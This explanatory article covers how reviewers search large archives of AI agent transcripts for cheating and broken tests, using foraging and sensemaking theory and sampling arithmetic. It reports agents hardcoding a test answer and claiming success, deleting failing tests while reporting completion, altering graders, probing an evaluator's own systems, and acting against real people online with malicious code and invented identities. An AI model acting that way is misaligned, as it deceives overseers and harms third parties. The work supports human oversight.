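# How human reviewers search large volumes of AI agent transcripts for problems

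## What agent transcripts contain and what reviewers look for

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, mostly without a person choosing them. Someone sets a task, such as repairing a program or finding a hidden file on a test network. The model chooses a first step, carries it out with a tool such as a command line, web browser or file editor, reads the result and chooses the next step. Software called a scaffold supplies the tools and passes messages between them and the model. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, and the written record of the run is called a transcript.

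Companies that build models, institutes that test them and firms that use them now hold thousands of transcripts. Some show an agent that cheated, damaged something or misreported its results, and others show a test that never worked. Reviewers read transcripts to find these cases but can open only a fraction of the transcripts, so they have to decide which ones to open, how much of each to read, and when to stop.

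### The parts of a transcript

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the usual order of messages in a transcript in *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 case study of agents attempting cybersecurity puzzles. A system message tells the model its role, then a user message gives it the task. The model replies with an assistant message that has up to three parts: reasoning (its working, which the scaffold may keep hidden), commentary (ordinary text about what it is doing) and a tool call. The next message contains the tool's output, and the cycle repeats from the model's reply. If a model in that study wrote a message without a tool call, the scaffold automatically added a user message urging it to continue, so user messages partway through these transcripts usually come from software.

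Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, add the instructions and settings that come before the loop, and the agent's submission and the grading that come after it. They want the grader's marking rules and decision kept too, since graders also make mistakes. Instructions can come from the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), the scaffold and the model's maker, so piecing together what the agent actually saw can take work. Reviewers need to do this because whether an action counts as a shortcut depends on what the rules allowed.

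Transcripts also contain timestamps, token counts and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*). Reviewers can sort thousands of transcripts by these fields without opening any of them.

The reasoning is often the most revealing part of a transcript, but also the least dependable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models had often written nothing in their reasoning about actions that broke the rules of a test. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes for each action, rarely wrote any for these. AISI did not have access to the full reasoning of two OpenAI models.

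In an invented example, an agent has to repair a small program that converts a date into the day of the year.

| Message | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Task | Make the program give the right day number for any date. Do not edit the tests. |
| 141 | Tool output | 41 tests pass, 1 fails: 1 March 2024 should give 61, program gives 60 |
| 142 | Reasoning | The leap-year rule still doesn't work. The tests only try one leap-year date. |
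| 142 | Tool call | Add a line to the program: for 1 March 2024, return 61 |
| 143 | Tool output | 42 tests pass |
| 144 | Commentary | Leap years now work correctly. |
| End | Grade | Pass |

The run passes and its closing message is reassuring, but the program still gives the wrong number for all other dates after February in a leap year. All the evidence is in message 142. Without the reasoning in that message, the only evidence would be one added line of code, which a hurried reviewer could mistake for an ordinary fix.

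The agent left the tests alone, as instructed, but it still misbehaved because it defeated the purpose of the task. Misbehavior here means any action that breaks the agent's instructions or defeats the purpose of its task, whether or not the agent intended it. Getting a high score this way is called reward hacking. Real cases look much like this invented one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) includes a transcript from everyday programming work in which an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. The agent removed a test that kept failing, mentioned the removal in its reasoning, and then reported the conversion as done, with a green tick.

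### How long transcripts are, and how many

In AISI's 2025 case study, nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. This produced 6,390 transcripts, most of them 100 to 800 messages long and many over 10,000 words. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word). These transcripts now look short, because by mid-2026 AISI was allowing 100 million tokens for a single run on one of its simulated networks.

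Token counts can overstate how much there is to read in a transcript. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) logged 1,300 runs on programming projects that they expected to take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, the mean was 27.2 million and the longest run reached 877.4 million. But a scaffold sends the earlier conversation to the model again at every call, and these totals include every resend. The models themselves wrote about 0.5% of the total, or roughly 150,000 tokens a run, which is about the length of a novel. Tool outputs add to that, but the reading load for one run is still far less than 27 million tokens. Token counts also depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens under one scaffold and 4.8 million under another.

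*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper about it. The agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents to handle parts of the work. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the sub-agents. If that figure contains little repetition, it comes to nearly ten million words, more than a reviewer could realistically read. The scaffold compressed the earlier conversation eight times to make room for more, so the main agent was sometimes working from a shortened version of its own history. The paper describes a "human attention bottleneck" because reviewing such runs takes scarce expertise and the ability to connect events that are far apart in the record, and reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the transcripts.

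Reviewers also face a large number of transcripts. The analysis in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covered 2,184 transcripts from 48 pairings of model and scaffold, and Zhang's analysis covered 8,600 programming sessions. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged it infeasible to read every transcript by hand, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). It instead used scanners, which are programs that read transcripts and flag some of them. A scanner is usually a language model with a written question to answer.

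Evaluators tend to have fewer transcripts when the runs are long, because long runs are expensive. A reviewer with thousands of medium-length transcripts has to choose which to read, while a reviewer with a handful of very long ones has to search within each. A method that helps with choosing transcripts may not help much with searching inside them.

### What a reviewer may be looking for

The most obvious target is misbehavior by the agent. AISI uses the word "cheating" for shortcuts to a goal that fall outside the task's scope or break its rules, without implying that the agent intended to deceive. Agents have looked up answers online, altered the code that grades them and returned fixed answers in place of working programs. Kirgis and colleagues cite misbehavior unrelated to the score, such as customer-service agents that charged or refunded people more than double the correct amount.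 They also point out that an agent that fails over a small syntax error receives the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a codebase.

A reviewer may instead want to know whether the test itself works. Missing software is a common fault. Transluce, a research organisation, found in 2025 that installing some packages that an agent had tried to use raised its success rate on a hacking benchmark from 68.6% to 78%. Time limits can also lower scores. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigated why a newer OpenAI model scored below its predecessor, and found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The instructions never mentioned the time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one did better. Other faults can raise scores, such as letting the agent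 get at the correct answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a category for this fault, alongside categories for tool failures, guessing and answer format.

A fault in a task is likely to affect many attempts at that task, and it often produces a pattern in the scores. Kirgis and colleagues began looking for faults in one benchmark by picking out tasks that almost every agent failed, and tasks on which more capable agents did worse than less capable ones. Misbehavior, by contrast, may occur in only one run of a task. When the aim is to catch rare and serious incidents, Kirgis and colleagues advise worrying mainly about misses, since a person can quickly check and discard a few false alarms. Estimating how often something happens requires limiting both misses and false alarms.

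The two targets also overlap. In the invented excerpt, the agent took a shortcut, but the test suite made that easy by including only one leap-year date. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, leaving it with no solution, and the model under test responded by trying to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. A reviewer who filed that transcript only under "broken test" would have missed the model's behavior, which was the more serious problem.

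Transcripts can also contain problems that nobody thought to look for. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This first clue led AISI to search the transcripts of all 122 runs of the exercise, partly with scanners and partly by hand. The transcripts showed that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI had not expected anything that severe.

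A scanner that checks only for known kinds of cheating can easily miss a new one. CAISI's scanners had an "other" category for cheating that fitted none of the listed types, but this helps only when the scanner classifies the new behaviour as cheating. The older remedy is to read transcripts without a fixed list of problems. In its 2025 case study, AISI read a sample of failed attempts this way and noticed one model submitting refusals as answers. Counts across all the transcripts then showed that this model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts.

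### Reading afterwards and approving as it happens

People can also check an agent's work by approving each action before it takes effect, as when a programming tool asks its user for permission to run a command. They see one action at a time, in the order the agent proposes them, and can stop any of them. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards is too late to stop anything, but can see the whole run and its outcome, jump to any point in it, and compare it with other attempts at the same task. In AISI's July incident, its general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and AISI concluded that monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner. Search is mainly a problem for finished transcripts, because reviewers have to choose which parts to read.

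### Measuring a search

Prevalence is the share of transcripts that contain the problem reviewers are looking for. Recall is the share of those transcripts that the search finds. Precision is the share of flagged or selected transcripts that contain the problem.

In AISI's incident, 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions, a prevalence of about 8%. If a reviewer had picked 20 of the 122 runs to read, and 4 of those were among the 10, precision would have been 4 out of 20, or 20%, and recall 4 out of 10, or 40%. AISI catalogued 19 actions in those 10 runs, so counting actions instead of transcripts would give different figures.

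Reviewers can easily measure precision by checking the transcripts they selected. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many problems are in the transcripts nobody opened. Dubois and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to read a sample of the transcripts that their scanner did not flag. Without an estimate of recall, the number of problems found is only a minimum, which is how Desai and colleagues present their rate of reward hacking.

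A hypothetical archive of 10,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain serious misbehavior, provides a common basis for comparing search methods. The reviewers do not know which 20. They have 40 hours in total and spend 10 minutes on each transcript they open, so they can read 240. Ten minutes is far too short for the longest runs described above, but it suits a short transcript, or a reader who goes straight to the passages around a suspicious action. A reviewer who opens one of the 20 might still miss the misbehavior.

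## Two theories of search: information foraging and sensemaking

Reviewers with 10,000 transcripts and 40 hours must repeatedly decide which group of transcripts to open next, which kinds to skip, and when to move on to another group. They also have to work out what the problems they find have in common. Two theories from the 1990s address these tasks. Information foraging theory concerns how people divide their time among sources of information. Sensemaking theory concerns how they organise what they find so that they can use it. Both came out of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where the psychologist Peter Pirolli and the computer interface researcher Stuart Card worked on each.

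### Searching as foraging

Biologists use optimal foraging theory to work out how an animal should search for food to gain the most energy for its effort. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied the theory to people searching for information, with useful information in place of energy. They compared a person searching for documents to a wolf hunting, and a person who sets up a filter to a spider waiting for prey. A reviewer who types in a query is like the wolf, and one who runs a scanner over every new transcript is like the spider.

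The central quantity in the theory is the rate of gain, R:

R = G / (time between patches + time within patches)

G is the total value of what the searcher finds. A patch is a group of items that the searcher works through together, such as one query's results or one cluster of transcripts. A reviewer spends the time between patches writing queries, running scanners and learning the rules of an unfamiliar task, and the time within patches reading.

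*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) develops the theory in three parts. The patch model covers how long to keep searching one group of items, and the diet model covers which kinds of item to pursue. The third part covers information scent, the cues a searcher uses to guess what an item contains before opening it. On the web, these cues are mostly titles and link text. For a transcript reviewer, they are the run's score, its length, any flags and the agent's closing message.

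Scent seems to strongly influence where people go. Card, Pirolli and colleagues found this effect in eight recorded web sessions in which people talked aloud as they browsed. The sample was small and the people were looking for ordinary information, but reviewers depend on cues too.

Pirolli and Card expected people to work with limited knowledge and settle for what was good enough. They did not claim that people calculate R or always search optimally. The formulas are therefore most useful as a standard for the best use of time under stated assumptions, and a reviewer can ask whether those assumptions hold.

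### When to leave a pile

Pirolli and Card applied the patch model to Scatter/Gather, a program that sorts a document collection into clusters and shows typical words and a few titles from each. Users pick the promising clusters, and the program sorts the documents in them into narrower clusters. Within a cluster, relevant and irrelevant titles appear in random order, so users find relevant ones at a steady rate. If the program listed the titles most likely to be relevant first, users would find many early on and fewer later.

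Because returns fall in this way, a searcher needs a rule for when to stop. Pirolli and Card took theirs from the ecologist Eric Charnov. The searcher should leave a patch when its current yield falls to the average yield of the whole search, including the time spent moving between patches.

Suppose a reviewer works through a pile of flagged transcripts, starting with the most suspicious, and finds 4 problems in the first hour, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. If other piles are similar, the best time to switch to a new pile depends on how long it takes to set one up.

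| Leave after | Finds | Finds per hour, half-hour set-up | Finds per hour, two-hour set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 4 / 1.5 = 2.67 | 4 / 3 = 1.33 |
| 2 hours | 6 | 6 / 2.5 = 2.40 | 6 / 4 = 1.50 |
| 3 hours | 7 | 7 / 3.5 = 2.00 | 7 / 5 = 1.40 |

If a new pile takes half an hour to set up, the reviewer should leave after one hour, because a second hour would bring only 2 finds, while moving on would bring 2.67 an hour. If a new pile takes two hours to set up, the reviewer should leave after two hours. Anything that makes new piles quicker to set up, such as a saved query or a scanner already running, should make reviewers leave each pile sooner.

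Sorting the pile also raises the best rate of finds. If the same 7 finds lay in random order, the reviewer would make about 2.33 finds per hour of reading and would do best to finish the pile, for an overall rate of 2 an hour including the half-hour set-up. Putting the suspicious transcripts on top raises the best rate to 2.67 an hour.

But a reviewer who leaves each pile after an hour misses 3 of its 7 finds. If there are plenty of piles, leaving early still yields more over 40 hours, with about 107 finds against 80 for someone who finishes each pile. With only ten piles, the reviewer could finish them all in 35 hours and make all 70 finds, so there would be no reason to leave early. Charnov's rule maximises finds per hour rather than recall. It suits collecting examples of what goes wrong in an archive far too big to get through, but is much less suited to finding every serious case.

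The rule also requires the searcher to know a lot. Eliassen (2009), in *Quantifying the adaptive*, asks how an animal could know the average yield of its habitat, or even its own current yield when it finds food by chance. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists among the model's assumptions a forager who is "completely informed" and learns nothing useful along the way. Reviewers opening a new archive start with little of this information. They learn how common problems are by reading, and the first few piles they read may not be typical.

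In practice people can use simpler rules. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a Canadian defence report on applying the theory to intelligence analysts, describes four cues that such rules can use: time spent in the patch, the number of items found, the time since the last find, and how fast finds are coming. It also cites experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which people tended to switch tasks when their rate of gain dropped below some threshold. So people can behave roughly as the theory predicts when they get regular feedback. They do not always do so, and some intelligence analysts would not leave their first query.

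Pirolli and Card also asked when a searcher should stop narrowing down a collection and start reading. They timed four Xerox researchers, themselves included, using Scatter/Gather on more than a million documents, and put the timings into a model of a search with a deadline. In the model, the best strategy was to keep re-clustering while relevant documents made up a small share of each cluster, and to start reading titles later in the search or once that share had risen. For reviewers, this favours a few rounds of quick filtering before any close reading. But the calculation depends on the filter keeping the relevant items. If it drops the rare serious cases early on, the rest of the search will look efficient even though it has missed them.

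### Which kinds of transcript to read

The diet model covers items that the searcher comes across one at a time and can take or ignore. Each kind has a profitability, which is its average value divided by the time it takes to process. The searcher ranks the kinds by profitability, starts with the best, and adds the next kind only if its profitability is at least the rate of gain from the kinds already included. That rate is:

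R = (λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + …)

Here λ is the number of items of a given type found per hour of searching, g is their average value, and t is the time needed to process one.

Bryant repeats an example of Pirolli's. A woman runs a small business by email and makes $10 on each order. She also gets junk mail, and one junk message in a hundred saves her $10, so each is worth 10 cents on average. Every message takes a minute to read. If orders arrive every four hours, handling only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute, so junk mail, at 10 cents a minute, is worth reading. If orders arrive every hour, they earn her about 16 cents a minute, and she should ignore the junk. Pirolli and Card stress that whether to include a kind of item depends on its profitability and on how plentiful the better kinds are, not on how common that kind is.

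An invented set of transcripts gives a less obvious result.

| Kind of transcript | Time to read | Share with a problem | Finds per hour of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flagged | 10 minutes | 1 in 5 | 1.2 |
| Long, flagged | 60 minutes | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| Short, unflagged | 10 minutes | 1 in 50 | 0.12 |

If a reviewer reads only short flagged transcripts and takes 5 minutes to locate each one, they find 0.8 problems an hour. Long flagged transcripts yield 0.5 an hour, so the reviewer should skip them, even though each is two and a half times as likely to contain a problem. If locating each short flagged transcript takes 20 minutes, the rate drops to 0.4 and the long ones become worth reading. The short unflagged ones are not worth reading in either case.

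The rule will therefore tend to push long runs out of the queue. Each takes an hour to read, but long runs also give an agent more chances to do something serious. One way to reduce the problem is to treat the passage, rather than the whole transcript, as the item. If a scanner points to the right twenty messages and the reviewer can judge them in 15 minutes, the long transcript's profitability rises from 0.5 to 2 finds an hour, and it goes to the top of the list.

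Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, considered an analyst whose new software delivers more periodicals of every quality. Under the foraging model, the analyst should then drop more of the poor ones. Similarly, a team that gets twice as many flags of all kinds should become choosier about which to read.

The most profitable kinds of transcript in an archive run out, whereas the diet model assumes an endless supply. Once the reviewer has read all the short flagged transcripts, the long flagged ones become the best available, followed by the unflagged ones. With a fixed archive that is already sorted, the diet rule means reading the most profitable kind first and working down the list until the available hours are used up.

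### Rare, serious and ordinary-looking cases

The Scatter/Gather studies counted every relevant document equally. If reviewers count finds that way, following the theory will lead them to common faults that are easy to spot. With 20 serious cases among the 10,000 transcripts, someone reading six at random each hour would find one about every 83 hours, or 0.012 an hour. A pile of minor faults that yields 2.67 finds an hour is more than 200 times as productive by this measure. A reviewer who maximised finds would spend all 40 hours on missing software and formatting errors, and might never reach a serious case.

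Pirolli and Card's theory allows an answer, because G stands for value and some finds can be worth more than others. A team can weight each find by its severity. If a minor fault counts as 1, a serious case would have to count as about 222 for random reading to match reading the pile of minor faults. If a scanner could produce a pile in which 2% of transcripts were serious cases, the reviewer would find 0.12 serious cases an hour and the break-even weight would drop to about 22. Many teams would surely consider an agent that attacks a real company more serious than 22 formatting errors, so for them the scanner's pile would be worth reading. To set the weights, the team also has to state, before it starts, how much more it cares about one kind of problem than another.

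Weights could also account for repetition. Pirolli and Card expected that returns would fall partly because relevant documents repeat one another. The thirtieth transcript in which an agent deletes a failing test adds to the count, but reviewers may learn nothing new from it. If the aim is to list failure types, the first example of each type should get most of the weight.

Weighting doesn't settle when to stop. A reviewer working through the 2% pile at six transcripts an hour has about a 55% chance of finding nothing in the first five hours. After five hours without a find, any rule based on recent finds would have sent the reviewer elsewhere. To stay, reviewers have to trust an estimate of what the pile contains more than their own results so far. For a kind of misbehavior that nobody has seen before, there is no such estimate and no assigned weight.

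Pirolli and Card mention in passing that foragers sometimes aim to reduce risk, as when human hunters hunt in groups and accept less food on average so that they are less likely to go several days without any. They had also watched market analysts share references so that they would miss fewer important publications. A review team could make a similar trade by reserving some of its hours for serious cases, regardless of yield. Reserving ten of the 40 hours would mean about 27 fewer minor finds. Those hours would turn up 1.2 serious cases on average if spent on the 2% pile, but only 0.12 if spent on random reading, so random reading has to be justified by its other uses, such as checking what the scanners miss.

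Weights and reserved hours do not help with a bad run that looks ordinary from outside, because it never gets into a pile. In the invented leap-year example, the pass and the closing message both pointed away from the problem, and the agent under review wrote that message. Web page authors can write misleading titles too, but most want the right readers to find their pages. An agent that has taken a shortcut may lead reviewers away, even without intending to, by reporting success in the usual words. Reviewers can partly protect themselves by using cues that the agent does not write, such as changes to files, commands run and network traffic. Network traffic alerted AISI's security staff to the July incident.

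### Finding categories that fit

Foraging theory assumes that the searcher can recognise something valuable. Early in a review, reviewers often cannot, because they have not yet settled what counts as a failure or how many kinds there are. Russell and colleagues studied this part of the work, which they called sensemaking. It consists of searching for a representation and then encoding information in it to answer the questions a task raises. A representation can be as simple as the columns of a table. For reviewers it is usually a list of failure types, with a definition of each and fields to fill in, such as the message number and the rule the agent broke.

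Their main case was a Xerox team that designed a training course on laser printers in 1989. The team had to use manuals and engineering documents, 300 to 6,000 pages per printer, to find out what 21 printers had in common. A lead group spent two months designing a standard form for describing a printer. Three groups then spent five months reading the documents and filling in the forms, and each group covered about 190 pages a day. Software then clustered similar entries to show which concepts a general course should teach.

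The form went through three major revisions. The first version had no place for a printer's components or the ways it could fail. A later version did, but it distinguished subsystems from components so vaguely that two people could describe the same printer quite differently. Similarly, a list of failure types may have no place for something that agents do, or its definitions may overlap, so that one reviewer files a run under "broken test" and another files the same run under "cheating".

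Russell and colleagues described sensemaking as a loop in which people choose a representation, fill it in, notice what it handles badly, and then add, split or merge categories to deal with the problem. They called what the representation handles badly "residue": information with no place in it, information that fits its categories poorly, and categories that nobody uses.

Suppose a list of failure types includes "deletes a failing test" and "returns a fixed answer", and a reviewer reads a run in which the agent repeated an unreliable test until it happened to pass. This behaviour fits neither type, and filing the run under the nearest one would hide it in an existing count. The reviewer can instead set the run aside with others that fit no type, where similar runs can collect until the team sees that it needs another type. CAISI's "other" category for cheating can serve this purpose, provided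 that somebody reads the runs in it.

The 1993 paper also breaks down the costs:

Total cost = cost of sensemaking + cost of the target task

Cost of sensemaking = finding a representation + finding the data + encoding the data

The target task is whatever the work is for. In the printer case it was the course outline, and for reviewers it might be an estimate of how often agents cheat. The printer team spent more than 75% of the project's time extracting and encoding the data. Russell and colleagues concluded that faster retrieval may help very little by itself, because people still have to read what they retrieve and put it into a usable form.

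They also compared a manual method with one that takes longer to set up but then runs faster. The second method is worth setting up only if the deadline is late enough. Suppose it takes 12 hours to write and test a scanner, which then cuts the reviewer's time from 10 minutes a transcript to 1. At 9 minutes saved per transcript, it takes 80 transcripts to make up the 12 hours, assuming the scanner makes no more mistakes than the reviewer would. For a batch of 50, reading the transcripts without a scanner is faster.

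Language models have changed the amount of work these steps take a good deal since 1993, since a scanner can find a passage and fill in the form in one step. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that people are moving from foraging for information to "farming" it. They ask a model for what they want and then refine the answer, so their effort shifts from visiting sources to shaping and correcting the output. This is a hypothesis, supported partly by an analogy to the spread of agriculture, but it describes one way of reviewing transcripts quite well: a reviewer asks a model for a list of the failures in an archive and edits the result. However, the failures are facts about particular runs, and a model's summary of them is another kind of scent, so somebody still has to open the transcripts to check it. The team may need to use the time it saves on reading and encoding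 for this checking and for getting the categories right.

Russell and colleagues found the same loop in every case they studied, including a business analyst's newsletter and a group of students planning an algebra course. They called their account incomplete. In all four cases they charted, people were organising material they knew to be relevant. The loop probably applies well to sorting transcripts reviewers have already found, but it is less useful for finding the few bad transcripts among thousands.

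### From transcripts to a list of failure types

Pirolli and Card brought searching and sensemaking together in *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, a 2005 paper on intelligence analysts. They drew on task analyses and on sessions in which analysts thought aloud. Rojo's slides on the paper, which share its title, summarise its two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts look for information, filter it, read it and extract what matters. In the sensemaking loop, they develop an explanation that fits the evidence.

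*Iceberg Sensemaking* (Berret and Munzner, 2022) lists, in order, the six stages the information passes through: external sources, a "shoebox" of possibly useful material, an evidence file, a schema, a hypothesis and a presentation. A schema here is the evidence arranged to make conclusions easier to draw. The right-hand column below shows an invented review of programming runs.

| Stage | What it contains | In a review of transcripts |
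|---|---|---|
| External sources | Everything the analyst could search | 10,000 transcripts, with task instructions and scores |
| Shoebox | Material that looks relevant | 150 transcripts in which the agent edited a test file |
| Evidence file | Passages that bear on the question | 40 excerpts, each with its message number |
| Schema | The evidence in a useful arrangement | Four failure types, with definitions and examples |
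| Hypothesis | A claim that the evidence could support or undermine | Agents delete tests mainly when the instructions demand a full pass |
| Presentation | Findings in a form others can use | The list of types, with counts, examples and known gaps |

The reviewers fill the shoebox by running a query or scanner and keeping what looks promising without reading it closely. They then read the 150 transcripts and copy out the passages that matter. An excerpt can mislead on its own, because an agent that edited the tests, for example, may have had permission to do so. The reviewers therefore need to check each excerpt against the instructions and the rest of the run. *VisPile* (2025) presents a tool that uses language models to help analysts sort documents into piles, with a design based on the 2005 model. It describes a similar check, in which analysts trace evidence back to the documents.

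Next the reviewers group the excerpts into types, a step that follows the 1993 loop of categories and residue. The types lead to questions about causes, and the reviewers form a hypothesis. Finally they write up the list of types so that someone else can apply it, which is a demanding test of the definitions.

Analysts can also move backwards through the stages. *Quoka Atlas of Scholarly Knowledge Production* (2021) describes how making a schema can lead people to reassess their evidence or look for more. For example, once the reviewers have a type for the agent that repeated an unreliable test until it passed, they need to know how often this happens. They can't find out from their shoebox, because they filled it with runs in which the agent edited a test file, and an agent can repeat a test without editing anything. They have to search the 10,000 transcripts again with a new query. A count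 from the old shoebox would be too low, and the error wouldn't be visible in the finished list.

The three activities of the foraging loop compete for the analyst's time. In Rojo's summary, they are exploring (searching widely), enriching (narrowing the collection) and exploiting (reading what remains). One of the paper's suggestions for easing this conflict was to combine a quick, rough assessment of a lot of material with careful work on a small part of it. Teams do much the same when they run lightweight scanners over a whole archive and read a selection of the flagged transcripts.

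The paper also warned that people in the sensemaking loop tend to overlook evidence against a hypothesis they already hold. The reviewers in the example could easily collect a dozen runs in which the instructions required all tests to pass and the agent deleted a test. Those runs would not show that the requirement made any difference. The reviewers also need runs with the same requirement in which the agent deleted no tests, and runs without it in which the agent deleted a test. The shoebox would contain runs without a deletion only if the agent had edited a test file in some other way.

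Some evidence suggests that the model fits this sort of work. *PIXAL* (2022) reports on interviews with analysts who had to explain anomalies in large datasets, and on observations of people using a tool built for that task. They first explored and grouped the anomalies, then formed hypotheses about them. The tool's designers thought this process resembled the 2005 model. Building a list of failure types is much like explaining anomalies, but a resemblance noted after the fact is weak support for such a general model.

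### How analysts actually work

Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, compared the 2005 model with how student intelligence analysts worked. They followed three teams, 14 people in all, through ten-week projects. Two teams had outside clients, and Kang and Stasko acted as the client for the third. They interviewed the teams, sat in on meetings and had access to the full edit history of the teams' shared web pages.

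For most of the project, the teams gathered sources, analysed them and wrote up results at the same time rather than in separate stages. A team might have polished reports on some topics while its documents on others were still unsorted. One team was still revising its basic map of the problem in the seventh week. Kang and Stasko also saw a team add a new source ten days before its deadline and, in another case, analysts discard a finished piece of analysis and start again.

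Kang and Stasko acknowledged that Pirolli and Card's model allowed for movement in both directions and had given designers many useful ideas. But they objected that it describes "how information transforms and how data flow, rather than how analysts work". They thought it had encouraged designers to build tools that each supported a single stage, which analysts had trouble fitting into the rest of their work. One analyst complained that the pieces all existed but nothing linked them together.

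These students worked on broad questions, such as the future of distance education, and none had to find a few bad records among thousands. Their instructor said they worked much as professionals do. The objection seems likely to hold for transcript review, since people checking agents' work have also changed their criteria as they went.

Other critics point to gaps in the model. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that the model explains little about how analysts reason their way to a hypothesis. Berret and Munzner object that the 2005 model introduces the schema only after the analyst has collected evidence. In their view, people start with unstated schemas, and the data already reflect the assumptions of whoever recorded them. They add that the main models of sensemaking concentrate on how it succeeds and largely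 leave out how it fails.

The point about schemas applies to transcripts too. Before a reviewer reads anything, someone has decided whether to keep the agent's reasoning, which tool outputs to truncate and what question to give the scanner. The invented review above began with edits to test files because someone already had an idea of what cheating looks like. Reviewers cannot avoid starting with such ideas, but they can write them down beforehand and read some transcripts that their first query did not select.

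The 2005 stages are still a good way to organise the records of a review. Each problem type on the list should link back to its excerpts, each excerpt to its transcript, and each transcript to the query that found it. But the stages make a poor timetable, because a team that fixes its list in the first week and spends the remaining weeks counting can't revise the list as it learns more. A team that keeps revising its list, as Kang and Stasko's teams did, needs to leave time to re-sort the transcripts it classified under the old definitions.

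## How much a search misses: sampling arithmetic and document-review trials

A reviewer with 40 hours can read 240 of the 10,000 transcripts in the invented archive. If the reviewer picks them at random, they will find 0.48 of the 20 bad transcripts on average, since 240 is 2.4% of the archive. The chance of finding at least one is about 38%:

1 − (1 − 0.024)²⁰ ≈ 0.38

So a reviewer who reads for a week will most likely find no problems. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need to read about 1,390 transcripts, which would take 230 hours.

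### What a clean sample rules out

If a random sample of n transcripts contains no problems, the prevalence is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a prevalence of p, the chance that all n transcripts are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 240 clean transcripts, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about 1.25%. In the invented archive, up to about 125 transcripts could still be bad.

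This assumes that the reviewer recognises every problem they read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* instead assumes that people notice 80% of violations and scanners notice 50%. To rule out a prevalence of 5% or more, a perfect reader would have to find no violations in 60 transcripts, while a person would need about 75 transcripts and a scanner about 120. By the same adjustment, if a reader who notices 80% of violations finds none in 240 transcripts, the upper limit on prevalence is about 1.6%.

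The calculation also treats transcripts as independent. Someone who reads all ten attempts at each of 24 tasks has read 240 transcripts but has checked only 24 tasks for faults. Sampling transcripts individually from the whole archive avoids most of this problem.

### Reading what a scanner ranks highest

Suppose a scanner ranks all 10,000 transcripts by suspicion, and the top 240 include 12 of the 20 bad ones. Recall is 60% and precision is 5%. By reading those 240, the reviewer finds 25 times as many problems as they would expect to find by reading transcripts at random for the same 40 hours.

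But the reviewer sees only the 12 finds and 228 false alarms, and would see the same if the archive contained 200 bad transcripts. To estimate how many the ranking missed, someone has to read a random sample of the other 9,760. Lawyers call the proportion of relevant documents in the discarded set "elusion". Here, 8 of the 9,760 discarded transcripts are bad, so elusion is 0.08%.

A rate that low is very hard to establish. If the reviewer spent another 40 hours on 240 random transcripts from the remainder and found nothing, then by the rule of three, there could still be about 122 missed cases, so recall could be as low as 12 out of 134, or 9%. The reviewer would have to read about 2,000 transcripts and find no problems in any of them to show that recall was at least 50%.

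A small random sample is much better at revealing a kind of problem that the scanner misses often. If the scanner's question leaves out a problem that occurs in 2% of the unflagged transcripts, a random sample of 60 of them has a 70% chance of including an example, and a sample of 240 has a chance above 99%. This seems a good reason to reserve some reading time for unflagged transcripts, even though a sample can't prove that rare problems are absent.

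The person checking the sample should preferably not know where it came from. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post from ACEDS, an association of legal-discovery specialists, lists sources of error that include the bias of checkers who know that every document they see has already been rejected. A team can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts in one queue and hiding the flags.

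### Estimating how many problems there are

Stratified sampling divides the archive into groups, or strata, and samples the more promising ones more heavily. Each find then counts for the number of transcripts it represents. The reviewer could spend the 240 readings like this:

| Group | Transcripts | Read | Found | Each find represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 100 | 100 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
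| Somewhat suspicious | 900 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All others | 9,000 | 50 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

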